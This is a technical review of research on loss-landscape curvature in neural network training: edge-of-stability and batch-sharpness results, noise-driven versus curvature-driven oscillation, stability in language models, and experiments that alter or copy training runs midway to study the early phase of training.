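Hessian-vector products are impractical for large language models because fast attention code usually lacks second derivatives and power iteration may need hundreds of rounds. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) instead search along the direction of the next update for the smallest learning rate $\eta_c$ that would raise the loss. They define the critical sharpness as $2/\eta_c$. To find $\eta_c$, they double or halve a guess until two successive guesses bracket it, then narrow the bracket by bisection, which takes five or six evaluations of the loss.

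For gradient descent on a quadratic, the critical sharpness is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, each weighted by the squared length of the gradient's component along its eigenvector. If a tenth of the gradient's squared length lies along a direction of curvature 100 and the rest along directions of curvature 1, the critical sharpness is 10.9, while the sharpness is 100. The two are equal only when the gradient points along the sharpest direction.

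Early in full-batch training of small networks on CIFAR-10, sharpness rose gradually, but critical sharpness, which is measured along the update, stayed nearly constant and then jumped to $2/\eta$. With smaller batches, both rose gradually from the start. A curvature measure taken along the update can therefore miss full-batch sharpening until it is almost complete.

The same team also applied the measure to saved copies of OLMo-2, an openly released language model with 7 billion weights, and found progressive sharpening throughout its training. This shows that sharpening also occurs at realistic scale, but it does not locate any regime boundary for plain SGD, because large models of this kind train with Adam-type optimisers and learning-rate schedules.

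## Measurements of curvature late in training

Gradient descent on a parabola diverges once $\eta\lambda$ exceeds 2, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the curvature. When deep networks are trained on the full batch, progressive sharpening usually raises the sharpness (the largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian) to about $2/\eta$, and the networks keep learning after that. With mini-batches, the sharpness stops rising before it reaches $2/\eta$, so other measures of curvature are needed to tell whether a run is close to instability.

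### The full-batch edge of stability

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, trained a tanh network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using full-batch gradient descent and squared error. With $\eta=2/600$, the sharpness dipped briefly and then rose for the rest of the run. The network reached 99 per cent training accuracy before the sharpness reached the limit of $2/\eta=600$. With $\eta=0.01$, the sharpness rose to the limit of 200 and then stayed at or just above it. From that point, the loss went up and down over short stretches but kept falling over long ones. Cohen and colleagues named this state the edge of stability.

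They also followed the weights just after the sharpness crossed the limit. The weights began to oscillate along the sharpest direction with growing swings, as they would under gradient descent on a parabola that sharp. At first the swings were too small to affect the loss, which spiked about 215 steps later and then resumed its fall. A simple calculation gives a similar delay. At a sharpness of 202 and $\eta=0.01$, each step multiplies the displacement by $1-2.02=-1.02$, so it grows a hundredfold in about 233 steps.

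A learning rate small enough to avoid the edge of stability is usually impractical. When Cohen and colleagues trained a VGG network on CIFAR-10 by gradient flow, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. Gradient descent would need a learning rate below about 0.0009 to stay stable along the same path. Even the small tanh network, trained with cross-entropy, needed 3,700 steps at a learning rate that avoided the edge, compared with 1,000 at a larger one. Networks sharpen less if they are wide or shallow or if the task is easy, so some runs never reach the edge.

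Under cross-entropy, sharpness drops late in training because the network becomes more confident, which makes the second derivative of the loss smaller.

### Why the loss keeps falling

Damian and colleagues explained the edge of stability in 2023 with a mechanism they call self-stabilisation. Let $x$ be the displacement of the weights along the sharpest direction and $y$ the amount by which the sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$. In simplified form, as *SGD at the Edge of Stability* sets it out, each step changes them by

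$$x_{t+1}=-(1+\eta y_t)\,x_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+\eta\left(\alpha-\tfrac12\beta x_t^2\right).$$

The first equation is the parabola's multiplier, $1-\eta\lambda$, with $\lambda=2/\eta+y$. In the second, $\alpha=-\nabla L\cdot\nabla\lambda_{\max}$ measures how fast ordinary downhill steps raise the sharpness, and $\beta$ is the squared length of the sharpness gradient, leaving out its component along the sharpest direction. The term with $\beta$ comes from the third derivative of the loss. Weights that swing a distance $x$ across a valley have an extra loss of $\tfrac12\lambda_{\max}x^2$, and gradient descent reduces it by moving to where the valley is less curved. The two equations produce a cycle:

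1. While $x$ is tiny, the sharpness rises by $\eta\alpha$ per step.
2. Once $y$ is positive, the swings grow by a factor of $1+\eta y$ per step.
3. When $x^2$ exceeds $2\alpha/\beta$, the sharpness starts to fall.
4. When $y$ becomes negative, the swings shrink until the sharpness can rise again.

For small cycles, the equations give a period of $2\pi/(\eta\sqrt{2\alpha})$ steps. If $\eta=0.01$ and the sharpness would otherwise rise by 0.05 per step, then $\alpha=5$ and a cycle takes about 200 steps.

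Damian and colleagues proved that the weights stay close to a smoother path, which follows gradient descent but is kept out of regions where the sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$. The loss falls steadily along that path. The actual loss is higher by about $x^2/\eta$, where $x$ is the distance the weights have swung from the path, so the swings add spikes to the long-term fall. The proof assumes that only one eigenvalue is near the limit, and it covers about one cycle of training.

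The limit on sharpness affects training examples differently. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) compared full-batch runs that stayed at the edge of stability with runs that left it when the learning rate was lowered, using 10,000 images of cars and trucks. Under squared error, staying at the edge sped up learning on mislabelled images and on images pushed far from the typical ones of their class. It slowed learning on typical images and those near the border between the classes. Learning sped up for a group of images only if the group's gradient pointed along the sharpest direction and stayed large.

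### Batch sharpness

Cohen and colleagues reported that under SGD the sharpness doesn't settle at any particular value. Later experiments found that it does plateau, at a level below $2/\eta$ that falls as the batch shrinks. In *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, a convolutional network trained at $\eta=0.01$ settled at a sharpness of about 131 with $B=50$ and 202 with the full batch. The full-batch stability threshold at this learning rate is $2/\eta=200$, so the sharpness in the $B=50$ run stopped rising well below it.

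Andreyev and Beneventano account for this in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*. Each SGD step uses the gradient of one mini-batch's loss, and the curvature that the step meets on that loss can be much higher than the curvature of the full training loss. Let $g_{\mathcal B}$ and $H_{\mathcal B}$ be the gradient and Hessian of the loss on mini-batch $\mathcal B$. Batch sharpness is

$$\frac{\mathbb E\left[g_{\mathcal B}^\top H_{\mathcal B}\,g_{\mathcal B}\right]}{\mathbb E\left[\|g_{\mathcal B}\|^2\right]},$$

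where the averages run over all possible mini-batches of size $B$. To second order, a step changes the loss on its own mini-batch by $-\eta\|g_{\mathcal B}\|^2+\tfrac12\eta^2g_{\mathcal B}^\top H_{\mathcal B}\,g_{\mathcal B}$. On average this is negative only if batch sharpness is below $2/\eta$. At exactly $2/\eta$, a typical step no longer lowers the loss even on the examples that produced it.

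When each example's loss is a parabola with its own curvature, batch sharpness can be much higher than full-batch sharpness. If one example in ten has curvature 100 and the rest have none, the full-batch sharpness is 10. Batch sharpness is 100 at $B=1$, about 24 at $B=9$ and about 10.2 at $B=900$. The sharp examples dominate batch sharpness at small batch sizes because they have both high curvature and large gradients.

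Andreyev and Beneventano trained a fully connected network, a five-layer convolutional network and a 14-layer residual network, mostly on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared error. In all three, batch sharpness rose during training and then hovered around $2/\eta$, whatever the batch size $B$. They call this the edge of stochastic stability. The full-batch sharpness stopped rising at the same time, at a lower value. The largest eigenvalue of the mini-batch Hessian, averaged over mini-batches, settled anywhere from $2/\eta$ to $4/\eta$ depending on $B$, which made it a less consistent marker.

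The loss also spiked occasionally during otherwise steady training. Batch sharpness is an average over mini-batches, so a run of unusually sharp ones can make several steps in a row overshoot. Batch sharpness then jumps, drops quickly and starts to climb again. A constant learning rate can therefore produce catapults long after the first steps.

### Oscillation without instability

Not every quantity that reaches $2/\eta$ signals instability. A fluctuating loss has stopped falling on average when the expected first-order gain of a step equals its second-order cost, which happens when

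$$\frac{\mathbb E\left[g_{\mathcal B}^\top H\,g_{\mathcal B}\right]}{\|\nabla L\|^2}=\frac2\eta .$$

Here $H$ is the full-batch Hessian. On the parabola with additive noise, the stationary averages satisfy this equation at every stable learning rate, even if the parabola is very flat. In networks, the ratio reached $2/\eta$ within a few steps and stayed there for most of training, including all of progressive sharpening.

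To distinguish the two effects, Andreyev and Beneventano made CIFAR-10 artificially easy by moving its ten classes apart until a linear classifier could separate them. The network barely sharpened, yet this ratio was still at $2/\eta$. They contrast noise-driven oscillation, which only changes in size when the settings change, with curvature-driven oscillation, which can then push the weights into another region. Batch sharpness near $2/\eta$ indicates the curvature-driven kind, and experiments that changed $\eta$ and $B$ mid-run support this.

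They also proved an instability theorem for the case where each example's loss is locally quadratic and $\eta\le2/\lambda_{\max}$, so the full-batch criterion is satisfied. If batch sharpness exceeds $2/\eta+c\eta$ for a certain constant $c$, the mean squared size of the mini-batch gradients grows exponentially, and the weights leave the region where the quadratic approximation holds.

The theorem's usefulness depends on the margin $c\eta$. In the example with one sharp parabola in ten, with batch size $B=9$ and $\eta=0.09$, batch sharpness is 24.4. This is above $2/\eta=22.2$, but the mean square of the weight still shrinks by 18 per cent per step. Batch sharpness equals $2/\eta$ at a learning rate of about 0.082, while the mean-square stability limit is 0.1. In one dimension, when all the parabolas share a minimum, batch sharpness always reaches $2/\eta$ at or before the mean-square limit,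 so crossing $2/\eta$ is necessary but not sufficient for mean-square instability. The evidence that networks settle at $2/\eta$ is therefore mainly experimental.

Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found that with momentum, batch sharpness settles near $2(1-m)/\eta$ for small batches and $2(1+m)/\eta$ for large ones, where $m$ is the momentum factor. They compute batch sharpness by averaging the ratio of curvature to squared gradient over mini-batches, instead of dividing the average curvature by the average squared gradient, which gives mini-batches with large gradients less weight.

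### The batch size at which SGD resembles full-batch training

As the batch grows, the curvature of a mini-batch's loss approaches that of the full loss, and the plateau of the full-batch sharpness approaches $2/\eta$. Andreyev and Beneventano plotted the plateau against the batch size $B$ and found a bend in every curve, which marks the critical batch size for curvature. Below the bend, the plateau rises steeply with $B$. Above it, the curve flattens and training behaves much like full-batch gradient descent.

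The batch size at which the bend occurs is not universal. It shifted when Andreyev and Beneventano changed the scale of the initial weights. In a convolutional network trained on 2,000, 8,000 or 32,000 images, larger training sets lowered the plateaus and moved the bend to larger batches. Andreyev and Beneventano suspect that the bend is linked to the batch sizes at which training speed or test accuracy changes, but they have not tested this.

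Stability theory near a minimum suggests that the gap between $2/\eta$ and the plateau in full-batch sharpness should shrink as a power of $B$, which would give a straight line on logarithmic axes. The measured gaps did not fall on a straight line.

For a network with fixed weights, the average top eigenvalue of the mini-batch Hessians exceeds the full-batch sharpness by an amount roughly proportional to $1/B$. Across networks trained at different batch sizes, this gap shrank more slowly, typically as $B^{-0.7}$, probably because each batch size led to different weights, with a different spread of curvatures among the examples. A calculation at a single set of weights therefore cannot predict the final sharpness.

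### Artificial noise

Andreyev and Beneventano tested whether gradient noise alone keeps the sharpness down by comparing SGD at $B=16$ with three kinds of noisy full-batch gradient descent. Only one of the three produced a plateau well below $2/\eta$. It gave the training examples random Gaussian weights at each step, which disturbs the gradient and the curvature together, as a mini-batch does. Another added Gaussian noise to each parameter separately, with the variance that SGD's noise has for that parameter. The third added noise of equal strength in all directions.

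Their explanation is that noise added to the gradient leaves the curvature of each step unchanged. If every example had the same Hessian, batch sharpness could never exceed $\lambda_{\max}$, and instability would begin only at $\lambda_{\max}=2/\eta$. They conclude that the usual stochastic differential equations can't predict where SGD settles, because these equations contain only the average Hessian.

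That conclusion is too strong for noise that changes with the weights. On the parabolas with different curvatures, SGD's noise has variance $s^2w^2/B$, where $s^2$ is the variance of the curvatures. Gaussian noise with exactly this variance, recomputed at each step, gives the same mean-square limit as SGD. The match depends on the noise growing with distance from the minimum, and in the right directions. This may be why Li and colleagues could match SGD's test accuracy with Gaussian noise of the same covariance, although they did not compare sharpness.

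### The stochastic sharpness gap

Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis give a different explanation of the low plateau in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*. They add noise to the self-stabilisation equations. Let $\sigma_u^2$ be the variance of the mini-batch gradient along the sharpest direction, which is roughly proportional to $1/B$. The displacement then changes by

$$x_{t+1}=-(1+\eta y_t)\,x_t-\eta\zeta_t,$$

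where $\zeta_t$ is random with mean zero and variance $\sigma_u^2$. For the sharpness to stop drifting, the mean of $x^2$ must still be $2\alpha/\beta$, just as without noise. For the mean of $x^2$ to stay constant as well, the noise added at each step must balance the shrinkage:

$$\left(1-(1+\eta y)^2\right)\frac{2\alpha}{\beta}=\eta^2\sigma_u^2 .$$

When $\eta y$ is small, the bracket is about $-2\eta y$, and the sharpness settles at

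$$\lambda_{\max}\approx\frac2\eta-\frac{\eta\beta\sigma_u^2}{4\alpha}.$$

The second term is the stochastic sharpness gap. The swings must have a certain average size to counteract progressive sharpening. Without noise, only instability can sustain them, so the sharpness stays near $2/\eta$. Gradient noise helps sustain the swings, so the sharpness can settle below $2/\eta$, where they would otherwise die out.

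Liao and colleagues tested the formula with plain SGD on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using three to five random seeds per setting. In a fully connected tanh network at $\eta=0.01$, they measured the gap from the full-batch plateau at five batch sizes between 50 and 1,000. The gap shrank as $B^{-1.27}$, whereas the formula for independent draws predicts $B^{-1}$. It fell from about 17 at $B=50$ to about 0.4 at $B=1{,}000$, where $1/B$ scaling would give about 0.85. Sampling without replacement explains a little of the difference, since correcting for it changes the predicted exponent to about $-1.07$ over this range.

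The measured noise variance $\sigma_u^2$ fell as $B^{-1.21}$, with an exponent close to that of the gap. The product $\beta\sigma_u^2$ also tracked the gap after being rescaled to match it at $B=50$. This supports the predicted dependence on batch size, but not the predicted size of the gap, which is sensitive to how $\alpha$ is measured.

The formula is least reliable where the effect is largest. In the convolutional network, the sharpness settled at 131 instead of about 200, so $\eta y$ is about $-0.69$, and the approximation $-2\eta y$ gives 1.38 for a bracket whose true value is 0.90. The derivation also treats $\alpha$, $\beta$ and the Hessian as constant, although they change during real training, and assumes that $x$ and $y$ are nearly uncorrelated.

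The two accounts also differ on the effect of artificial noise. In Liao and colleagues' formula, any noise along the sharpest direction lowers the plateau, but Andreyev and Beneventano saw no drop when they used noise that does not itself change the curvature. Both could be right, because noise spread evenly over hundreds of thousands of directions has very little variance along the sharpest one. Adding noise only along that direction, with the same variance as SGD noise has there, would test the formula directly.

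### Softening, sharpening and edge regimes

Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, mapped how training reaches the edge by varying the learning rate from $10^{-7}$ to about 1, with six values in each factor of ten. They trained a two-layer tanh network, a four-layer convolutional network and a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, always with $B=4{,}096$ and for 200,000 steps. All runs of one network began from the same weights. They used ten optimisers, including plain SGD, and plotted the final sharpness and loss against the learning rate. Three regimes appeared in all three architectures:

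| Regime | Final sharpness as $\eta$ rises | Final loss | Successive gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rate softening | Falls below its initial value | Barely lower than at the start | Almost parallel |
| Middle-rate sharpening | Rises | Falls increasingly fast | Alignment breaks down near the edge |
| High-rate edge | Falls in proportion to $1/\eta$ | Low until training breaks down | No longer aligned |

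Two measurements on successive gradients $g_t$ and $g_{t+1}$ mark the boundaries. One is the cosine of the angle between them, which is close to 1 while training follows gradient flow. For plain SGD, the other is

$$\rho_t=\frac{\|g_{t+1}-g_t\|}{2\,\|g_t\|},$$

which estimates how far a finite step departs from gradient flow. On a parabola it equals $\eta\lambda/2$, so 1 per cent corresponds to $\eta\lambda=0.02$ and 100 per cent to the stability limit. In the tanh network, $\rho_t$ was well below 1 per cent in the softening regime and grew towards 100 per cent through the sharpening regime. It gives an earlier warning than the cosine, which changes only in proportion to $\eta^2$ when steps are small. Both need only gradients, so they take much less computation than the Hessian.

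At low and middle learning rates, the runs also overlapped when Lee and Lee plotted them against $\eta$ times the number of steps. Runs at different small rates therefore follow almost the same path and stop at different points along it. The softening regime consists of runs that ended during the early drop in sharpness, which other researchers had seen within single runs. Some of them would sharpen with more steps, so the boundary between softening and sharpening depends on the 200,000-step budget as well as on $\eta$.

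The edge is different because the learning rate itself sets the final sharpness, which was about $2/\eta$ in every architecture once plain SGD reached the edge. If the learning rate is high enough that $2/\eta$ is below the initial sharpness, the run shows no progressive sharpening. The three architectures reached the edge at different learning rates because each has its own curve of sharpness against training time. Lee and Lee used a single large batch size to make ordinary sharpness the right measure, so their results can't show whether these boundaries follow $\eta/B$.

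### Language models

The evidence for the stochastic edge comes mostly from small image classifiers. Andreyev and Beneventano state that they tested only image classification, and their main experiments used squared error, under which gradients don't fade as the network becomes confident. Large language models are trained with cross-entropy and Adam, so measurements on them can test whether training settles near a stability limit under very different conditions.

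Meterez and colleagues traced the stability boundary of a language model, and their experiment also shows how close training was to that boundary. On a quadratic approximation of the loss, with Adam's step sizes frozen, the original settings sometimes diverged, but halving the learning rate at the same batch size always gave a stable run. The original learning rate was therefore at most twice the stable limit. The boundary is diagonal at small batch sizes, which fits a stochastic edge, and flat at a batch size of 1,024, which fits the full-batch edge.

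Cai and colleagues reached a partly different conclusion in 2026 with language models of up to 1.7 billion weights. According to Meterez and colleagues, Cai's group found large-batch training at the edge of stability but small-batch training well inside it. Meterez and colleagues attribute the difference to the length of the tests, which ran for at most 50 steps. Fifty steps at a small batch size process very little text, so a slow instability might not show up. The tests also changed only the learning rate, so they can't distinguish a limit on $\eta$ from a limit on $\eta/B$.

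The test by Meterez and colleagues also has weaknesses. Before they removed the 1 per cent of text sequences with the most extreme curvature, nearly all settings diverged after a single large spike, caused by rare words and rarely active neurons for which the frozen step sizes were far too large. The test also measures whether a quadratic copy of the loss diverges, not batch sharpness, so it supports a stability limit that depends on batch size without showing that batch sharpness sits at $2/\eta$ in language models.

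### A solvable transition between the two edges

A model with a fixed Hessian can show why the stochastic edge gives way to the deterministic edge at a specific batch size. In *A Solvable Model of Adaptive Learning Rate Rescaling*, Lavie, Lauditi and Pehlevan (2026) studied linear regression on random combinations of the inputs. They used normalised SGD, which takes steps of equal length and is equivalent to plain SGD with a learning rate inversely proportional to the length of the current gradient. As the loss falls and the gradients shrink, the effective learning rate grows until it reaches the stability limit. In deep networks trained at a fixed learning rate, the curvature rises to that limit instead.

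The result depends on the number of features and the batch size, each relative to the input dimension $d$. With fewer features than input dimensions, the model can't represent the whole target, and the remaining error keeps the gradients from vanishing. With enough features, mini-batch fluctuations limit the learning rate when the batch is small, and the limit is $2/\lambda_{\max}$, as in full-batch training, when the batch is large.

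For a given Hessian $H$, the mean-square condition for the stochastic edge in this kind of model is approximately

$$B=\sum_i\frac{\eta\lambda_i}{2-\eta\lambda_i},$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $H$. When the steps are small, each term is about $\eta\lambda_i/2$, and the condition becomes $\eta/B\approx2/\sum_i\lambda_i$, a cap on temperature. For 100 directions of curvature 1, it gives $\eta=2B/(100+B)$, which is 0.18 at $B=10$, 1 at $B=100$ and 1.98 at $B=10{,}000$. In this small example, the learning rate approaches its ceiling of 2 but never reaches it.

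When $d$ is very large and only a small fraction of the eigenvalues lie near the top, the transition becomes sharp. The learning rate reaches $2/\lambda_{\max}$ at a finite ratio of $B$ to $d$, and increasing the batch size further gives almost no gain. Lavie and colleagues derived this critical batch size and confirmed the phases in simulations of the model.

The transition also affects training speed. At the stochastic edge, a larger batch can reach a given loss in fewer steps with almost the same total computation, but at the deterministic edge it can't once there are at least as many features as input dimensions. Lavie and colleagues nevertheless distinguish the critical batch size at this transition from the one that McCandlish and colleagues defined through training speed. Their experiments on linearised residual networks, trained on a version of CIFAR with five million images, agreed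 with the predicted effects of batch size and width. The model and these networks both have fixed features, so their curvature cannot rise during training and they do not explain progressive sharpening.

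## Experiments that change or copy a run midway

Mini-batch noise and steps that are too long for the curvature can produce the same fluctuating loss curve. An experimenter can tell the two causes apart by saving the weights at some step, changing one thing, continuing the run, and comparing it with an unaltered continuation. Both runs share the network, data and starting weights, so a difference that recurs over several random seeds must come from the change.

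### Oscillation driven by noise or by curvature

*Edge of Stochastic Stability* (Andreyev and Beneventano) distinguishes noise-driven from curvature-driven oscillation by how a run responds to a change made midway through training. Noise-driven oscillation can occur even where the loss is nearly flat. In curvature-driven oscillation, the steps overshoot and the swings grow.

Their simplest example of noise-driven oscillation has two training examples with losses $\tfrac12(x-1)^2$ and $\tfrac12(x+1)^2$. The average loss has curvature 1 and its minimum at zero. SGD with $B=1$ follows

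$$x_{t+1}=(1-\eta)\,x_t+\eta\,\xi_t,$$

where $\xi_t$ is $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. This is the parabola with additive noise, so for $\eta<2$ the variance of $x$ settles at $\eta/(2-\eta)$, which is 1/3 at $\eta=0.5$ and 3 at $\eta=1.5$. Raising the learning rate from 0.5 to 1.5 midway therefore makes the variance nine times larger and has no other lasting effect. The variance also climbs to its new level without overshooting, because each step removes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap.

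As a control, Andreyev and Beneventano simulated this parabola with many examples, drawing their minima from a Gaussian, and raised the learning rate in stages. At each stage the fluctuations grew and settled again, until the rate passed the stability limit of 2 and the loss diverged. The curvature ratio used to tell when the loss has stopped falling on average stayed at $2/\eta$ throughout, so it did not predict the divergence.

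When a deep network is near its stability limit, slightly raising $\eta$ or cutting $B$ can change its curvature. The response shows whether noise or curvature was driving the jitter. If the jitter grows and settles at a higher level, noise was driving it, but if the loss spikes and the weights then settle somewhere flatter, curvature was. This second response is called a catapult. Formally, a catapult occurs when the weights leave every region in which quadratic approximations of the examples' losses hold. In practice, experimenters look for a spike in the loss and in the measured curvature.

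Cutting $B$ is especially informative, because a run that becomes unstable when only the batch size falls can't have been limited by full-batch sharpness alone. In the two-example parabola every example has the same curvature, so a smaller batch adds noise but can never make the run unstable. But in the parabolas where one example in ten has curvature 100 and the rest have none, with $\eta=0.08$, the mean square of the weight shrinks by 32 per cent per step at $B=9$ and grows by 48 per cent per step at $B=4$. The full-batch sharpness is 10 in both cases, well below $2/\eta=25$.

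### The four changes in a trained network

Andreyev and Beneventano first changed the training settings at different points in a run. Changes made before batch sharpness (the expected curvature of a mini-batch's own loss along its gradient) had reached $2/\eta$ altered the size of the oscillations, and training continued. The same kind of change made after batch sharpness had reached $2/\eta$ caused a catapult. The network was oscillating in both cases, so oscillation alone did not predict how the run would respond.

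They then tried all four changes on 32,000 CIFAR-10 images. Most of their other runs used 8,000, but with so few images a network may have too little left to learn for sharpening to resume.

| Change | Threshold $2/\eta$ | First response | Later behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise $\eta$ | Falls | Loss and batch sharpness spike | Batch sharpness settles near the new threshold, and full-batch sharpness ends lower |
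| Lower $\eta$ | Rises | Batch sharpness dips | Progressive sharpening resumes |
| Raise $B$ | Unchanged | Batch sharpness drops | Progressive sharpening resumes |
| Lower $B$ | Unchanged | Loss and batch sharpness spike | Batch sharpness returns to the threshold, and full-batch sharpness ends lower |

Full-batch sharpness was below $2/\eta$ before and after the destabilising changes. If it set the stability limit, raising $\eta$ or cutting $B$ by these amounts should not have destabilised training. The brief dip after lowering $\eta$ is harder to explain. Andreyev and Beneventano suspect, but did not test, that the gradients change their alignment with the sharp directions.

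A catapult after a small increase in $\eta$ shows that the run was close to a stability limit. If sharpness starts rising again after $\eta$ is cut, this shows that the limit, not the shape of the loss surface, had been holding the curvature down. Cohen and colleagues had earlier cut the rate in full-batch training, and sharpness resumed its rise. The fine-tuning test that separates subregimes 2A and 2B also lowers the rate midway, but its criteria are accuracy and the connections between the final networks.

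Interventions matter even more with momentum, because no theorem yet shows that batch sharpness above a threshold is sufficient for instability there. Andreyev and colleagues restarted momentum runs from saved weights and found catapults after raising $\eta$, cutting $B$ or, at small batch sizes, raising the momentum factor $m$. The effect of $m$ helps to tell the regimes apart. Their formulas for where batch sharpness settles imply that raising $m$ from $0.5$ to $0.9$ lowers the small-batch level from $1/\eta$ to $0.2/\eta$ but raises the large-batch level from $3/\eta$ to $3.8/\eta$, so this change should destabilise a small-batch run and move a large-batch run further from instability.

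If multiplying $\eta$ by $k$ causes a catapult, the stability limit lay between $\eta$ and $k\eta$, so only a response to a small change shows that the run was near the limit. A tenfold increase, for example, would destabilize a run at a fifth of its limit. Catapults also occur occasionally at constant settings once a run is at the limit, so a single spike soon after a change could be one of these. Continuing several copies of the run without the change would show how often that happens.

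### Copying a run

Copying experiments keep $\eta$ and $B$ as they were and change only the random draw of mini-batches. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, used them to find when that draw stops affecting which region of the loss surface a run ends in:

1. Train a network for $k$ steps and copy its weights $W_k$.
2. Train the two copies to the end with different data orders and different random alterations of the images, which gives weights $W^1$ and $W^2$.
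3. Measure the error $\mathcal E$ at 30 evenly spaced points on the straight line between $W^1$ and $W^2$.
4. Repeat for many values of $k$.

The barrier is the gap between the worst error on the line and the mean error of the two copies:

$$\max_{0\le\alpha\le1}\mathcal E\big(\alpha W^1+(1-\alpha)W^2\big)-\tfrac12\big(\mathcal E(W^1)+\mathcal E(W^2)\big).$$

Frankle and colleagues counted copies as linearly connected when the barrier between them, averaged over three initialisations with three pairs of data orders each, was below 2 percentage points.

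When they copied at initialisation, only a small network on MNIST, called LeNet, passed this test. For all the larger networks, the error between the copies rose to the level of guessing. The copies became connected later, at these points in training (the errors are on test images):

| Network and dataset | Copies connected from | Share of training | Error at that point (%) | Final error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
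| LeNet, MNIST | Initialisation | 0% | – | 1.7 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Step 1,000 | 1.5% | about 20 | 6.3 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Step 2,000 | 3% | about 25 | 8.3 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | Epoch 28 | 16% | about 33 | 22 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Epoch 18 | 20% | about 55 | 24 |

Frankle and colleagues therefore divide training into an unstable phase, in which the mini-batches determine which linearly connected region the run ends in, and a stable phase, in which the region is already fixed. Judging by their errors, most networks still had a lot to learn when the unstable phase ended.

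Copies made later also have fewer steps left to drift apart, which could produce the same trend. To check this, Frankle and colleagues restarted the learning-rate schedule and trained every copy for a full-length run, whatever the value of $k$. On the two CIFAR-10 networks, the barriers were indistinguishable from the original ones, so the state of the weights at step $k$ accounts for the change.

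Linearly connected copies can still end training far apart. Two ResNet-20 copies made at step 2,000 ended up separated by more than half the distance that the network travels during all of training. The final distance between copies shrank gradually as $k$ grew, and neither this distance nor the number of test images that the copies classified differently changed abruptly where the barrier disappeared. Identifying the boundary therefore depends on measuring the barrier, and the result also depends on which images are used. For ResNet-50, the boundary came later on training images than on test images, and for Inception-v3 it did not appear on training images at any step tested.

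### What changes in the network during the early phase

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, repeated the copying experiment while tracking the neural tangent kernel. They measured the distance between the kernel matrices at two times as one minus the cosine of the angle between them, with each matrix treated as one long list of numbers. Dividing this distance by the 0.4 epochs between measurements gives the kernel's speed of change.

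In a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the error barrier between copies fell to nearly zero if the run was copied after two or three epochs. The kernel changed quickly over the same epochs, then slowly at a constant speed. Because lowering the learning rate could by itself slow the kernel's change, Fort and colleagues also trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 at a constant learning rate, with momentum, and saw the same pattern.

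They also tested how useful the kernel had become. They trained the network normally for some epochs, replaced it with a model linear in the weights around their current values, and finished training with that model. Switching after three or four epochs reduced the error at least threefold compared with switching at initialisation. Switching after 30 to 90 epochs matched a full run of 200 epochs. In the lazy regime, switching later would not have helped, because the kernel hardly changes.

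Once the early phase was over, the linear model also did as well as the full network when the network continued training from the same point at a very low learning rate. In the first few epochs, the full network did better even at that rate, and its advantage disappeared along with the barrier. Several changes therefore happen together, but Fort and colleagues did not alter the kernel separately, so their measurements don't show that the kernel's slowdown determines the final region.

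Directly altering a network's early weights gives some evidence about which of their features matter. Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020), in *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training*, did this with pruned networks, which visibly lose accuracy when they start from unsuitable weights. They trained a network, removed the 20 per cent of weights closest to zero, reset the others to their values at an early step $k$, and repeated the process. A ResNet-20 with 16.8 per cent of its weights left could match the full network's accuracy if those weights were reset to their values at step 500 or later. Resetting to a step later than 2,000 gave essentially no further gain.

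They then disturbed the weights at step 500 before training the pruned network again. The network did no better than if it had started from its original random weights when they shuffled the weights within each layer, or when they kept the signs from step 500 but took the sizes from initialisation. Keeping the sizes and restoring the initial signs did less damage. The network also tolerated random noise of about half to one standard deviation of its initial weights, and somewhat more at step 2,000. Larger disturbances generally did more harm (a correlation of $-0.67$ between size and accuracy at step 500), but some small ones did far more harm than their size would suggest. The early steps therefore produce particular combinations of weights that a draw from the same overall distribution can't replace.

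Correct labels speed up these changes but are not essential. Training the network first to tell how far an image had been rotated, a task that needs no labels, put it in as good a state after 40 epochs as ordinary training did after 1.25. Training first on random labels didn't help. These experiments measure how well a pruned network trains, so they describe the early phase but don't show when it ends for the full network.

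### Tiny perturbations

In an ordinary copying experiment, the copies receive different mini-batches at every step after the split, so a barrier between them could come from the accumulated noise or from the network's sensitivity to a small initial difference. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, isolated the sensitivity by training both copies with the same mini-batches, the same image alterations and deterministic arithmetic, and making one small change to the weights of one copy at a chosen step. Without that change, the two copies ended up identical.

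The experiments changed a run with either a rescaled gradient from another mini-batch, which points in a direction that training might well take, or Gaussian noise scaled in proportion to each layer's initial weights. The standard setup trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps at $B=128$, with a learning rate that rose to 0.1 over the first 2% of training and then fell linearly.

Changing the weights at initialisation by 0.01 per cent of their size led to a large barrier in training loss. Even changing a single weight was enough, which is a smaller disturbance than the rounding differences between ordinary hardware runs. After 0.5 per cent of training, or 125 steps, the same small changes had much less effect. After half of training, only changes of about 10 per cent of the initial weights' size left a barrier.

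These results show that stability increases gradually, so the early phase has no single end point. A network becomes robust first to a tiny nudge, then to continuing mini-batch noise, and much later to a large displacement. In a direct comparison, Kwok and colleagues confirmed that one nudge the size of a single step's noise gives lower barriers than training on different mini-batches from the same step onwards. Step 2,000 in the experiments of Frankle and colleagues is therefore the point at which ResNet-20 could withstand ordinary mini-batch noise for the rest of training.

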